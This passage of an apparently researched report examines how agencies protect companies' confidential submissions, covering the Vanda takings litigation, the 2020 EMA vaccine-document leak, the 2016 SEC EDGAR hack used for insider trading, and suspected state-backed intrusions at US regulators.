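In January 2025 Judge Bonilla ruled for the government. He held that the FDA could not have taken the dissolution specifications from Vanda, because the agency itself had proposed them. BioSpace's *Vanda Loses Confidentiality Complaint Over FDA's Talks With Generics Developers* quotes his observation that Vanda "did not develop or propose the approved rates".

He also found that the specifications had no value as secrets. Generic manufacturers can measure or estimate in a laboratory how quickly a drug dissolves, and the test method was public. The remaining claims failed because Vanda had already described its impurity testing and particle-size control in a published patent application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States*. Under *Monsanto*, an owner who publishes a trade secret loses the property right.

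The judge's point about the origin of the specifications is less decisive than it seems, because the FDA worked out its alternatives from data that Vanda had submitted, and courts have often protected such recalculated data in FOIA cases. But the ease of measuring the specifications also supports the ruling. If a competitor can get much the same figure by testing tablets, disclosure does the owner little harm.

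A ruling for Vanda might also have made it harder for the FDA to review generic drugs. The judge noted that the agency could hardly match a generic's specification to the brand-name drug's without telling the generic manufacturer what the brand-name specification was.

Vanda appealed to the Federal Circuit in February 2025, and the appeal was still pending in late November 2026. The 2025 ruling depended on the facts about Vanda's information, so the Congressional Research Service thinks another drug company could still win a takings claim against the FDA.

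### The dispute over FDA rejection letters

A new FDA policy could lead to such a claim. When the agency decides it cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining what is wrong. It used to publish these letters only after approving the drug. In September 2025 it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and said it would publish future letters soon after sending them.

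In April 2026 an anonymous drug company petitioned the FDA for notice and a chance to respond before publication. The company argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs could violate the Trade Secrets Act or be a taking, and that the law on publishing records of approved drugs did not authorise this. The Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA had not acted on the petition by late November 2026, but had asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the safety and efficacy problems described in these letters.

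*Monsanto* suggests that some of the companies' losses would not require compensation. If a letter reveals that a drug did not work in a trial and the company's share price falls, the fall reflects the drug's prospects, not the loss of a secret. The company has a better argument if the letter helps competitors design their own trials. The FDA says publication could help other companies avoid similar deficiencies, which comes close to conceding that the information has competitive value.

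The filing date may matter here too. Under FDA regulations, trade secrets and confidential commercial information are not available for public disclosure. A company that applied before September 2025 could argue that these regulations were a promise like the one in the 1972 pesticide law. The government could reply that companies that applied later knew about the new policy, but an announcement gives weaker notice than a statute and does not by itself change the regulations.

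### Can an agency avoid paying by promising nothing?

*Monsanto* gives the government an incentive to promise companies less confidentiality. The Court required compensation only where the law had guaranteed confidentiality, as Boyd emphasised in an *Indiana Law Journal* article soon after the ruling. An agency can probably publish companies' data without paying if it warns them before they file that it may do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could use this approach for future drug applications by specifying how much confidentiality companies should expect.

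If Morten is right that agencies can authorise disclosure by regulation, a new rule could make it lawful to disclose files that an agency already holds as well as future ones. But the rule could not undo a promise on which companies had already relied, so the government might have to pay for disclosing the older files even though the officials who released them had committed no crime.

The case for letting agencies limit their promises of confidentiality is that companies receive something valuable in return. Monsanto continued to develop pesticides and file data after the 1978 amendments, which suggests that it valued access to the US market more than secrecy. The public also has an interest in knowing whether a pesticide is safe, and an agency that had to pay for every disclosure might publish too little.

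O'Connor's dissent supports stronger protection for submitters. She thought companies should be able to rely on the Trade Secrets Act without a separate promise in every regulatory law. This would suit companies that deal with several agencies, and would prevent the government from treating a criminal ban on disclosure as if it gave them no assurance of confidentiality.

The majority's reasoning also has limits, so an agency that promises nothing may still have to pay. The Court assumed that the company submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for a benefit, and it required the conditions on that benefit to be rationally connected to a legitimate government interest. An agency that obtains documents by subpoena or inspection gives the company no licence in return, so it would have more trouble arguing that the company accepted the risk of disclosure. A small company that sells only in the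 United States also has less choice about submitting data than Monsanto, which could sell abroad.

Refusing to promise confidentiality would also make companies less willing to volunteer information, as the FDA's spokesperson warned in 2020. An agency that relies on voluntary submissions may therefore prefer to promise confidentiality and accept some liability if it breaks the promise.

### Claims and payments

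The rulings say much more about companies' right to sue than about what they recovered.

| Case | Information at issue | Legal basis | Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kramer* (1980) | Identity of an exclusive supplier | Tort | Claim could proceed | Unclear |
| *Airborne Data* (1983) | Unsolicited proposal for government work | Implied contract | Government breached the contract | The *Vanda* ruling that describes the case gives no sum |
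| *Monsanto* (1984) | Pesticide safety data | Taking | Claim possible for secrets filed from October 1972 to September 1978 | None in the ruling |
| *Jerome Stevens* (2005) | Manufacturing process for a thyroid drug | Tort | Claim for $1.3 billion could proceed | Unclear |
| *Vanda* (2024 and 2025) | Drug specifications and manufacturing details | Taking and implied contract | Company lost on both; appeal pending in November 2026 | None |

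## What was taken from the European Medicines Agency in 2020?

In 2020, intruders broke into the computer systems of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, and copied companies' documents on the COVID-19 vaccines it was reviewing. Some of those files later appeared on the internet with misleading additions.

### From the break-in to the leak

In early December 2020 the EMA was a few weeks from deciding on two vaccines, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and the other from Moderna. The agency noticed an employee's account logging in at unusual times, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). Intruders had been using the account to get in.

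The agency disclosed the attack on 9 December but gave no details in its first announcement (*Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*). Pfizer and BioNTech said the same day that the intruders had accessed documents about their vaccine, but that nobody had breached the companies' own systems (Kemp and Hennop, 2020, *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency*). On 14 December, Moderna said the attack had exposed documents from its pre-application discussions (Oakes, 2021, *Updated*).

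Hyppönen (2020) pointed out in *Mikko Hyppönen comment* that BioNTech could protect the research on its own systems but not the copy at the regulator.

In later updates, the EMA said the breach affected only one IT application, which it did not name, and that the intruders were mainly looking for COVID-19 data. The leaked material came from the folders and mailboxes of several users, so that one application evidently gave access to a lot of data.

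The Italian security firm Yarix found 33 megabytes of the files on an underground forum and dated the first posting to 30 December, according to The Independent's *EU regulator*. The EMA confirmed on 12 January 2021 that some companies' documents were online. Three days later it added that the leak included EMA emails from November, and that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it.

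### Trade secrets and embarrassing emails

The leakers published about 20 documents, or roughly 900 pages, according to *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an early 2021 analyst's note from the Dutch Ministry of Health that relied on the Dutch investigative news site Follow the Money. The documents included emails between the agency's top managers, confidential reports by its scientists and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. All dated from the second half of November and concerned the approval of the Pfizer vaccine. Yarix counted 50 files, according to FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*. The counts may differ because the leakers combined material or posted more than one collection.

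The emails that attracted the most political attention could embarrass the agency and the European Commission, but they contained no company secrets. On 19 November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said publicly that the EMA could approve both vaccines by the end of the year. An agency official wrote that day that a call with a European commissioner had been "rather tense" and "at times even a bit unpleasant". Another email warned that both vaccines still had unresolved issues. *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) quotes these messages as evidence of political pressure.

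The scientific reports and company presentations were commercially more sensitive because they contained measurements from Pfizer's production batches. But Patnaik and Hordijk found that the documents did not explain how Pfizer had corrected a manufacturing problem. A competitor would have learned about the problem but not the solution, which is the part closest to a trade secret.

The intruders took more than they published. Nolte's *Update on cyberattack* (2021), a presentation to the pharmaceutical industry, reports that the agency and its investigators checked each stolen document for trade secrets and personal data, but gives no figures for what they found. The agency's annual report for 2021 acknowledged that the intruders had accessed personal data, according to Healthcare IT News' *Europe’s medicines watchdog publishes new report identifying COVID-19 lessons learned*, though the vaccine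 makers had said that trial participants were not identifiable.

### The dispute over intact RNA

The Pfizer vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a coronavirus protein. The body makes the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. mRNA breaks easily, and a broken strand may not produce the complete protein. "RNA integrity" is the percentage of the mRNA that is intact.

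The BMJ, a British medical journal, received the leaked files from anonymous senders and described them in *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021). In an email of 23 November, a senior EMA official reported that RNA integrity had fallen from about 78% in the batches made for clinical trials to 55% in the proposed commercial batches. Patnaik and Hordijk give similar figures, with a range of 69% to 81% in the trial batches and an average of 59% in the commercial ones, some of which were as low as 51%.

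The trials had tested a vaccine with more intact mRNA than the one Pfizer was preparing to sell, so the EMA could not assume that the trial results applied to the commercial version. Nobody yet knew why the level of intact mRNA had dropped. The agency raised two "major objections" with Pfizer and asked many other questions.

Two days later, another official wrote that mRNA integrity in the latest batches was back at around 70% to 75%, which made the agency "cautiously optimistic". Health Canada, which was reviewing the same vaccine, told the BMJ that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process until integrity matched the trial batches. The EMA said that further information from the company had resolved the issue. It considered the amount of broken mRNA too small to be a safety risk, but did not comment on whether that amount could make the vaccine less effective.

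Pfizer described the questions as part of normal regulatory review, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine faced EMA manufacturing concerns ahead of emergency nod*. The company told the BMJ that an official laboratory in Germany tested every batch before release. It would not explain the original drop or say what percentage it was aiming for.

Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher in Zurich, told Patnaik and Hordijk that he saw no serious problem. BioNTech's early trials had produced immune responses with one microgram of mRNA, and the approved dose contains 30. If the percentages apply by weight, a dose from a 55% batch would still contain about 16.5 micrograms of intact mRNA. Such a batch would probably have had some effect, but an immune response does not guarantee protection against disease, so the agency had good reason to ask about the percentages.

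The emails are better evidence that the EMA checked the vaccine than that it gave in to pressure. Officials wrote down the problem, challenged Pfizer and saw better results before the agency recommended approval. The BMJ still found it unclear exactly how the company had satisfied the agency.

### Real emails under false titles

When the EMA first said that hackers had manipulated the correspondence, it did not say what they had changed. A European Commission spokesperson repeated the warning at a press briefing the same day. According to Patnaik and Hordijk, the Commission called the briefing an hour after answering their team's questions about political pressure.

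On 25 January the EMA clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles. Yarix found the collection under the title "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!"

Most of the manipulation the agency described was therefore selection and labelling rather than forgery. According to MyJoyOnline, the agency had also mentioned "comments or additions by the perpetrators", but did not identify these changes. The Dutch Ministry of Health noted Follow the Money's complaint that the agency refused to provide proof, citing the police investigation.

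The agency needed to warn readers about the additions, but the word "manipulated" also cast doubt on genuine emails that embarrassed the authorities. The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported at the time that the EMA had not confirmed whether the passages about pressure were real, but the statement of 25 January left little reason to doubt them.

An agency can investigate a competitor's theft of a formula without discussing the formula in public. But if someone alters the agency's files and publishes a misleading version, the agency has to respond or let that version stand. The obvious response is to publish the originals, but these contain the company's confidential information, and the police may want to keep them as evidence.

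The EMA referred readers to its published assessment reports instead. Its report on the Pfizer vaccine called the quality "sufficiently consistent and acceptable". The BMJ could not find out how the leaked percentages compared with the minimum that regulators required. The EMA, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator all treated that minimum as confidential. The FDA suggested asking Pfizer, which declined to give a figure.

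An agency in this position can ask the company to agree to the release of a single figure instead of publishing everything. It can also let an independent body compare the leaked files with the originals and report any altered passages.

Some experts thought the agency should have been more open from the start. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug regulation at the University of Sydney, told Patnaik and Hordijk that exchanges about production quality "should not be secret". Her argument is strong for test results that affect patients, because publishing them early would have left the leakers less to reveal. It is weaker for details of how a company fixes its process, which competitors could copy. Greater openness also would not stop someone from putting a false title on a genuine document.

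### Who broke in?

The EMA did not name a culprit in any of its updates. The public accusations come from journalists' unnamed sources. In December 2020 Dutch and German broadcasters reported that a foreign power was probably responsible. In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, citing people close to the investigation, blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies, according to Reuters (2021).

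According to Gizmodo, De Volkskrant's sources described two separate intrusions. They said Chinese hackers entered through a German university in the first half of 2020, and Russian hackers entered later that year and stole the documents that appeared online.

CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, draws on the same newspaper report to explain the method. According to the summary, the intruders posed as colleagues in emails to selected employees and gained access to the agency's email traffic. There they found a token that the agency had emailed to a new user for setting up two-step verification, which requires a second check in addition to the password. They used the token to register their own device, so the second check did not keep them out.

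The EMA has not confirmed these details. The newspaper's sources said the Russian hackers had access for more than a month, which is hard to reconcile with the EMA's own account. The agency's head, Emer Cooke, told the European Parliament on 10 December that the attack had taken place "over the last couple of weeks", according to Medical Xpress' *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (2020). The investigation was at an early stage, so she may not have known when the attack began.

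The motive is also uncertain. De Volkskrant's sources said the Russian hackers mainly wanted to know which countries were buying the vaccine and how much. CCDCOE suggests that this information could have helped Russia sell its own vaccines. But a commercial motive does not explain why anyone would publish the files under hostile titles. Before the newspaper report, the Dutch ministry's analyst thought that a campaign to discredit the agency would be consistent with a state being responsible, but that nobody could yet identify the perpetrator with certainty.

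The Dutch police's high-tech crime team took part in the investigation. It was still open on 30 June 2021, according to Nolte. There seems to be no public record of any charges or of how the investigation ended.

### Did the theft do any harm?

The attack did not delay the vaccines. The agency recommended the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December and Moderna's on 6 January, according to Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed*. It had promised decisions by 29 December and 12 January.

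There is no public evidence that a competitor gained from the files, but such a gain would be hard to detect. Another developer of mRNA vaccines could have inferred from the emails that mRNA integrity of around 70% to 75% might satisfy regulators, which would have been useful because specific guidance for these vaccines did not yet exist. A government that kept the unpublished documents for its own manufacturers would have had no reason to reveal that it had done so.

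The leak appears to have had little effect on public trust, at least in the Netherlands. The Dutch Ministry of Health reported in early 2021 that conspiracy theorists and vaccine sceptics had shared news of the leak widely, but that few other people paid attention. Willingness to be vaccinated was rising. This is limited evidence, since the report covers one country for a few weeks and willingness might have risen faster without the leak. The ministry's analyst warned that the hackers could publish more files when the agency approved the AstraZeneca vaccine, which it was due to do very soon.

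### What the agency changed

The EMA hired an outside security firm in December 2020. The firm, the Dutch police, the EU's computer emergency team and the agency then checked the records of what the intruders had opened. Nolte told the industry in June 2021 that the agency knew every document the intruders had accessed and had informed all the companies concerned. The agency held two meetings with all of these companies, and the incident was formally closed at a meeting on 7 May.

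The agency also said it had strengthened its defences and was reviewing its security strategy and governance. In EMA's *Annual activity report 2020* (2021), its Management Board praised the "swift reply" to the attack. These statements include no specific measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency still sends login tokens by email. An agency has good reason not to publish details of its defences, but companies that must send it their secrets need another way to check those defences.

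In a review of EU bodies, the European Court of Auditors cited the EMA attack as a case in which hackers manipulated data to undermine trust in vaccines, SecurityWeek reported. The court's *EU bodies must step up their cybersecurity preparedness* (2022) recommended binding security rules for all EU bodies, because they are so closely connected that a weakness in one can expose the others.

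## How did traders profit from filings stolen from the SEC?

In 2016 hackers copied companies' unpublished results from the SEC's filing system, and traders used them to buy and sell shares before the companies announced the results. Unlike the EMA's intruders, who published some of what they took, these hackers needed the results to stay secret until the traders had finished trading. Most public information about the scheme comes from the SEC's civil complaint and a criminal indictment, and apparently no court has tested either at trial.

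### Why test filings held real results

Companies send the SEC their annual and quarterly reports through EDGAR, the Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis and Retrieval system. A company can first send a test filing to check that EDGAR will process the document properly. Companies chose what to put in these tests, and some included actual quarterly earnings they had not yet released, according to the SEC (2019).

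They probably tested with real figures for convenience. Shortly before an announcement, the finished report is ready to send, and a test with invented figures might miss a fault in the real file. But this meant that the SEC's servers held information that could move share prices, which the agency did not need until the official filing arrived.

### How the hackers got in

The SEC accused Oleksandr Ieremenko, a hacker living in Kyiv, of bypassing EDGAR's login controls and then reaching the test files. The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, testified to senators that the intruders had exploited a defect in EDGAR's custom software (quoted in Kimpel, 2017, *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*).

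In *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey said that the hackers sent deceptive emails, infected computers with malware and used "directory traversal", in which an attacker alters the file path in a request so that a server returns files from restricted folders. Between May and October 2016, they copied thousands of test filings to a server in Lithuania.

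The indictment also charged Artem Radchenko, another Kyiv resident, who allegedly recruited traders to use the stolen results. The traders shared part of their profits with Ieremenko, directly or through others, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019).

The SEC alleged that the thefts lasted from at least May to at least October 2016, while prosecutors dated the conspiracy from February 2016 to March 2017. The longer period may include preparations and later attempts to regain access.

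### One trade, minute by minute

Prosecutors described a trade on 19 May 2016 in the shares of a company they called Public Company 1. All times are in the afternoon, New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32 | A test filing for the company reaches EDGAR |
| 3:38 | The hackers steal it and copy it to the Lithuanian server |
| 3:42 to 3:59 | A trader buys about $2.4 million of the company's shares |
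| 4:02 | The company publishes its second-quarter results and forecasts record earnings for 2016 |
| Over the next day | The trader sells all the shares for a profit of more than $270,000 |

The trader made about 11% in roughly a day. The first purchase came ten minutes after the test filing arrived, so someone must have been watching for new files with a trader ready. The company had exposed its results for only half an hour.

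When stolen results looked bad, traders could sell the shares short. The complaint also explains stock options and contracts for difference, which suggests that some defendants used them. A contract for difference pays out according to how a share price moves, so a trader can profit without buying the shares.

The SEC alleged that the traders made at least $4.1 million by trading before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016. That averages about $26,000 per announcement, so the May trade made roughly ten times the average.

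Several traders often used the same stolen results. The complaint lists the approximate number of occasions on which each of the eight trading defendants traded, from 18 for the least active to 121 for Andrey Sarafanov, a Russian. The total is 508, or about three for each announcement. Some traded through accounts in other people's names, as the FDA chemist Cheng Yi Liang had done, but the overlap in their trades exposed them. An SEC enforcement director said staff analysed the trading and found the "common element" behind the defendants' success.

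Unlike Liang at the FDA, the hackers had no duty to the SEC not to trade on what they learned, so the SEC based its fraud case on the deception they used to obtain the files. The Trade Secrets Act did not apply because no federal employee had disclosed anything.

### The earlier thefts from newswires

Ieremenko had already stolen company results from commercial newswires, which companies often use to send announcements to the media and investors at an agreed time. Between 2010 and 2015, he and another hacker took more than 100,000 unpublished press releases from these services, and traders made over $100 million from them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Dubovoy et al* (2021). At least once, a trader told the hackers which releases to steal.

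The SEC sued in August 2015 and persuaded the court to freeze the defendants' assets, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. Ieremenko stayed in Ukraine, and by May 2016 he was allegedly taking files from the SEC itself. Most of the traders the SEC accused in the EDGAR case had earlier traded on the stolen press releases. The agency linked every accused trader except David Kwon of Los Angeles to the newswire thefts, either personally or, for companies, through the person who controlled them.

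The newswires and EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, held much the same information at about the same time, so EDGAR was an obvious substitute once the newswire scheme had been exposed.

### Why the chairman did not know for months

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and said the weakness in the test-filing software was "patched promptly", according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). Clayton did not specify the month in his statement. The trading described in the complaint ended in October, which suggests that staff had fixed the weakness by about then.

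Clayton took office in May 2017 and learned of a possible intrusion only in August, through an investigation by the agency's enforcement division. The intrusion had been discovered at least seven months earlier. He started an internal review and announced on 20 September that the hackers might have enabled illegal trading.

The staff who fixed the software may have seen only a technical fault, whose significance became clear when investigators connected it with well-timed trades. But EDGAR's technical staff would have known that test filings could contain unpublished results, or could have found out by opening a few of the copied files. Checking trades in the shares of the companies whose filings were copied might have exposed the scheme much sooner.

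The delay probably did not prolong the thefts, since the SEC had already fixed the weakness. But companies kept sending test filings without knowing that someone had stolen earlier ones, so they had no particular reason to leave out their real results.

The agency's first account was also incomplete. In October, Clayton disclosed that one stolen test filing contained the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*. Staff found this through forensic work after the September announcement.

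### What happened to the defendants

The criminal indictment has apparently not led to a trial. *Two charged with hacking SEC computers in trading scheme* (Porter, 2019) reported that both men were fugitives when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in January 2019. The U.S. Secret Service (2020) publicised a reward in the case, and its most-wanted page offered up to $1 million for information leading to their arrest or conviction.

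The SEC's civil case had more results.

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Oleksandr Ieremenko, hacker | Default judgment with a penalty of $12,405,045 |
| Andrey Sarafanov, trader in Russia | Default judgment with a penalty of $3,283,305 |
| Sungjin Cho, trader in Los Angeles | Settled for a $175,000 penalty and limits on his trading |
| Ivan Olefir, trader in Ukraine, and his company Capyield Systems | Settled for a joint penalty of $250,000; limits on Olefir's trading |
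| Igor Sabodakha, trader in Ukraine | Settled for $318,553 in profits, interest and penalty |
| David Kwon, trader in Los Angeles | Settled for $181,728 in profits and interest, with no penalty |
| Victoria Vorochek, Sabodakha's wife | SEC agreed to drop the charges |
| Spirit Trade, a Hong Kong company | Unclear |

Kwon and Sabodakha settled first, according to the SEC's *Foreign National and American Trader Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020). The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Igor Sabodakha* shows that Sabodakha neither admitted nor denied the allegations. His payment covered trades he had made in his wife's account. The SEC later decided not to seek a penalty from Kwon because he had cooperated, according to its *Notice Regarding Judgment as to Defendant David Kwon* (2020).

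Cho, Olefir and Capyield settled in November 2020, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020). Law360's *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ieremenko et al* put Cho and Olefir's alleged profits at nearly $2 million, almost five times the combined penalty of $425,000. The SEC may have accepted what it thought it could collect, but it did not explain the amounts in its announcement.

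According to the SEC, the court entered default judgments in July 2021 against Ieremenko and Sarafanov, who had never responded to the complaint. Each penalty was three times the illegal profits, the maximum the law allows. Sarafanov's was based on his own gains of $1,094,435. A person who passes on inside information can be penalised for what the recipients earn, so Ieremenko's penalty implies total profits of $4,135,015.

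A month earlier, the same court had ordered Ieremenko to pay $318,987,117 in the newswire case. It had allowed the SEC to notify him by email and by a notice in the international edition of The New York Times. He now owes more than $331 million in total, which the US government is unlikely to collect while he remains out of reach.

The settlements in the EDGAR case total about $925,000, less than a quarter of the alleged profits. Two men who ignored the case owe another $15.7 million. Nobody appears to have gone to prison for the EDGAR thefts, whereas Liang served a five-year sentence for trades that earned slightly less. Liang worked in Maryland, where agents could arrest him. Two of the EDGAR traders lived in Los Angeles, but prosecutors did not charge them in the indictment of Ieremenko and Radchenko.

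### Did investors or companies recover anything?

The SEC's announcements of the settlements and default judgments mention no payments to investors or to the companies whose filings the hackers stole. In the newswire case, however, criminal courts had ordered some traders to pay restitution, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Reaches Settlements with Traders in Newswire Hacking and Trading Scheme*.

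Investors who sold shares in Public Company 1 between 3:42 and 3:59 missed the rise that followed. Brokerage records could identify many of them, but it is hard to say how much the theft cost each one, because most would probably have sold anyway, to someone else, at a similar price.

The companies' losses are even harder to measure. A drug maker whose manufacturing process leaks may face a new competitor for years, but Public Company 1 published its results 24 minutes after the hackers took them, so competitors learned nothing beyond what they could read that afternoon. The company would struggle to prove damages even if the law let it sue the SEC over poor security.

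### What the SEC changed

In October 2017 the SEC was conducting several reviews, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *SEC Chair Clayton Updates 2016 EDGAR Cyber Breach Disclosure* (2017). The general counsel's office oversaw one, which examined how staff had responded to the intrusion. It is unclear whether the agency disciplined anyone as a result. Another was to identify every current or planned system holding personal data or market-moving information, including the Consolidated Audit Trail, a planned database of orders and trades across US markets. That database would be a far more valuable target for hackers than EDGAR's test filings.

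Clayton told Congress that the agency was hiring more security staff and that he would ask for money to modernise its technology, according to FIA's *SEC hacked* (2017). The GAO had already warned about weaknesses in the SEC's systems.

The agency's inspector general had been examining a wider programme to redesign EDGAR. Auditors looked at six of the 29 software updates that the SEC installed between October 2013 and September 2016, a period that includes most of the known thefts. They credited the agency with better planning since 2014, but the public version of their report omits non-public information about the system. The SEC Office of Inspector General's separate *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes*, completed in September 2018, made 14 recommendations.

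In February 2019 the SEC also changed the deadlines for investment funds' non-public monthly reports on their holdings, to fit its approach to data management and cybersecurity. Collecting sensitive data later, or not at all, leaves less for a thief to steal. Similarly, keeping real results out of test filings would have made the 2016 break-in almost worthless to traders.

Better security at the SEC protects only one of the places that hold a company's results before publication. In December 2021, the agency accused Vladislav Kliushin and four others of hacking two firms that help companies prepare reports and file them through EDGAR (SEC, 2021). A court entered final judgment against Kliushin in May 2025. The SEC (2025) put the scheme at $80 million, almost 20 times the profit that traders allegedly made from the EDGAR files.

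## What have state-backed intruders taken from agencies that hold business secrets?

Foreign governments are suspected in several break-ins at US agencies that hold business secrets, but public accounts rarely identify a company secret that the intruders copied. The traders who used stolen EDGAR filings exposed themselves through their profits, but a government can read a regulator's files without trading on them or publishing them, so investigators may learn only that someone gained access to a computer.

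| Agency and period | Business secrets it held | Known access or loss | Suspected intruder | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control bureau (BIS), 2006 | Product details in licence applications | 33 infected computers; no evidence that data left | Users of Chinese servers, not identified | Unknown |
| FDIC, 2010 to 2013 | Banks' living wills | 12 workstations and 10 servers; loss unclear | Chinese government | Unclear; staff found the first intrusion in October 2010 |
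| Commerce Department, 2023 | Unclear what the mailboxes held | Access to email accounts | Hackers based in China | Unclear |
| Cyber agency (CISA), January 2024 | Chemical plants' security plans | Possible access; no evidence that data left | Nobody named | Probably three days at most |
| Treasury, 2024 | Unclear | Access to some unclassified documents | Chinese state-sponsored hackers | Unclear |
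| Bank regulator (OCC), 2023 to 2025 | Bank examination records | Access to about 150,000 emails | Nobody named | About 21 months |

### Export licences at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether companies may export technology with both civilian and military uses. Makers of encryption hardware had to give BIS detailed designs to get a licence, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked*.

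On 13 July 2006 a senior BIS official was locked out of his computer after three failed attempts to log in. Technicians traced the problem to another computer in the bureau, which had also been trying to contact two outside addresses after hours. In his *Statement for the Record*, David Jarrell (2007) told Congress on the department's behalf that technicians had found 33 infected machines by 18 August. One had apparently been preparing files to send out when staff isolated it.

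The Commerce Department searched eight months of firewall logs but could not establish when the intruders first got in. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut off its own internet access and had to replace hundreds of computers, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*. Press reports said the hackers had worked through Chinese servers, but that does not show who they were.

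Hackers based in China breached the Department of Commerce again in July 2023. They got into the email accounts of the Secretary and of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025).

Jarrell told Congress that BIS had no evidence of lost data in 2006, but the bureau may have failed to detect a theft. When the inspector general's testers posed as intruders, they sent more than 100,000 invented records out of three BIS networks, and the bureau discovered this only four days later.

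### Repeated intrusions at the FDIC

In October 2010 staff at the FDIC, the deposit insurer, realised that skilled intruders were in its network. The intruders had reached the computer of the chairwoman, Sheila Bair, but nobody briefed the agency's top officials until August 2011, a month after she left, according to Fortune's *FBI Probes FDIC Hack Linked to China’s Military* (2016). In 2012 staff were still checking whether the intruders had gone.

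The same group compromised FDIC computers again in 2011 and in April 2013, according to the *Interim Staff Report* (2016) by the Republican staff of the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. It said the intruder was "believed to have been the Chinese government". In internal messages, senior FDIC officials had blamed hackers sponsored by China's military, but they did not explain why, and congressional staff could not keep copies of the messages. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that it was hard to tell where attacks came from without definitive proof.

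The FDIC held the largest banks' living wills, but there seems to be no public account of what these intruders copied. The agency's confirmed losses came from its own staff. Allison Aytes took living wills in 2015, and another employee left that October with a storage device holding more than 100,000 files. The committee's staff reported that the second breach affected 30,715 banks and other entities and about 40,000 people.

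### Chemical plants' security plans

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept a database of chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. An intruder broke into it between 23 and 26 January 2024. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the agency found no evidence that data was taken, but that the intruder may have had access to the plans.

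CISA wrote to the affected organisations on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion (CISA, 2024). A plant whose security plan had leaked would have wanted to change its guards' routines or locks much sooner. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intruder remained unidentified, so there is no firm basis for calling the attack state-backed.

The Treasury attributed the breach it disclosed in December 2024 to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Fortune (2025) reported that they entered through an outside provider and reached some unclassified documents and the computer of Janet Yellen, then the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether the documents included companies' secrets.

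### Twenty-one months in bank examiners' email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, regulates national banks, federal savings associations and the US branches of foreign banks. Banking Dive reported that intruders had access to more than 100 OCC email accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, from May 2023 to February 2025.

The intruders used a service account at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Such accounts run automated tasks rather than belonging to a person. This one had administrator powers and could open other users' mailboxes. Microsoft hosted the email system and a contractor managed it. On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team warned the OCC that the account was behaving unusually. The person using it had connected through a commercial virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The OCC disabled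 the account and described the intrusion in a letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

Over the next two months, the OCC described the damage in more serious terms. On 26 February it announced that the breach affected a limited number of accounts and that there was "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". On 8 April it told Congress that the intruders had accessed highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in examinations, according to The Record's *US banking regulator reports on ‘major’ cyber incident involving senior officials’ emails*. The letter of 14 April confirmed that some of this information had come from the banks.

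The emails may also have contained material more useful to an attacker. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly send the OCC reports on their cyber defences and weaknesses. Banks also send it the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for information that can identify the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. As of mid-April, the OCC had not told banks whether the hacked emails included any cybersecurity information. A security executive warned that criminals could use the stolen material to extort banks or plan further attacks.

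Nobody seems to have publicly identified the OCC intruders. In a June 2025 letter to the Treasury Secretary, four financial trade associations cited the OCC and Treasury breaches as examples of the threat from nation-states (SIFMA, 2025), but they offered no evidence that a state had attacked the OCC. Quietly reading regulators' email for 21 months suits espionage, but criminals could also have had a use for the emails.

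### When the banks stopped sending files

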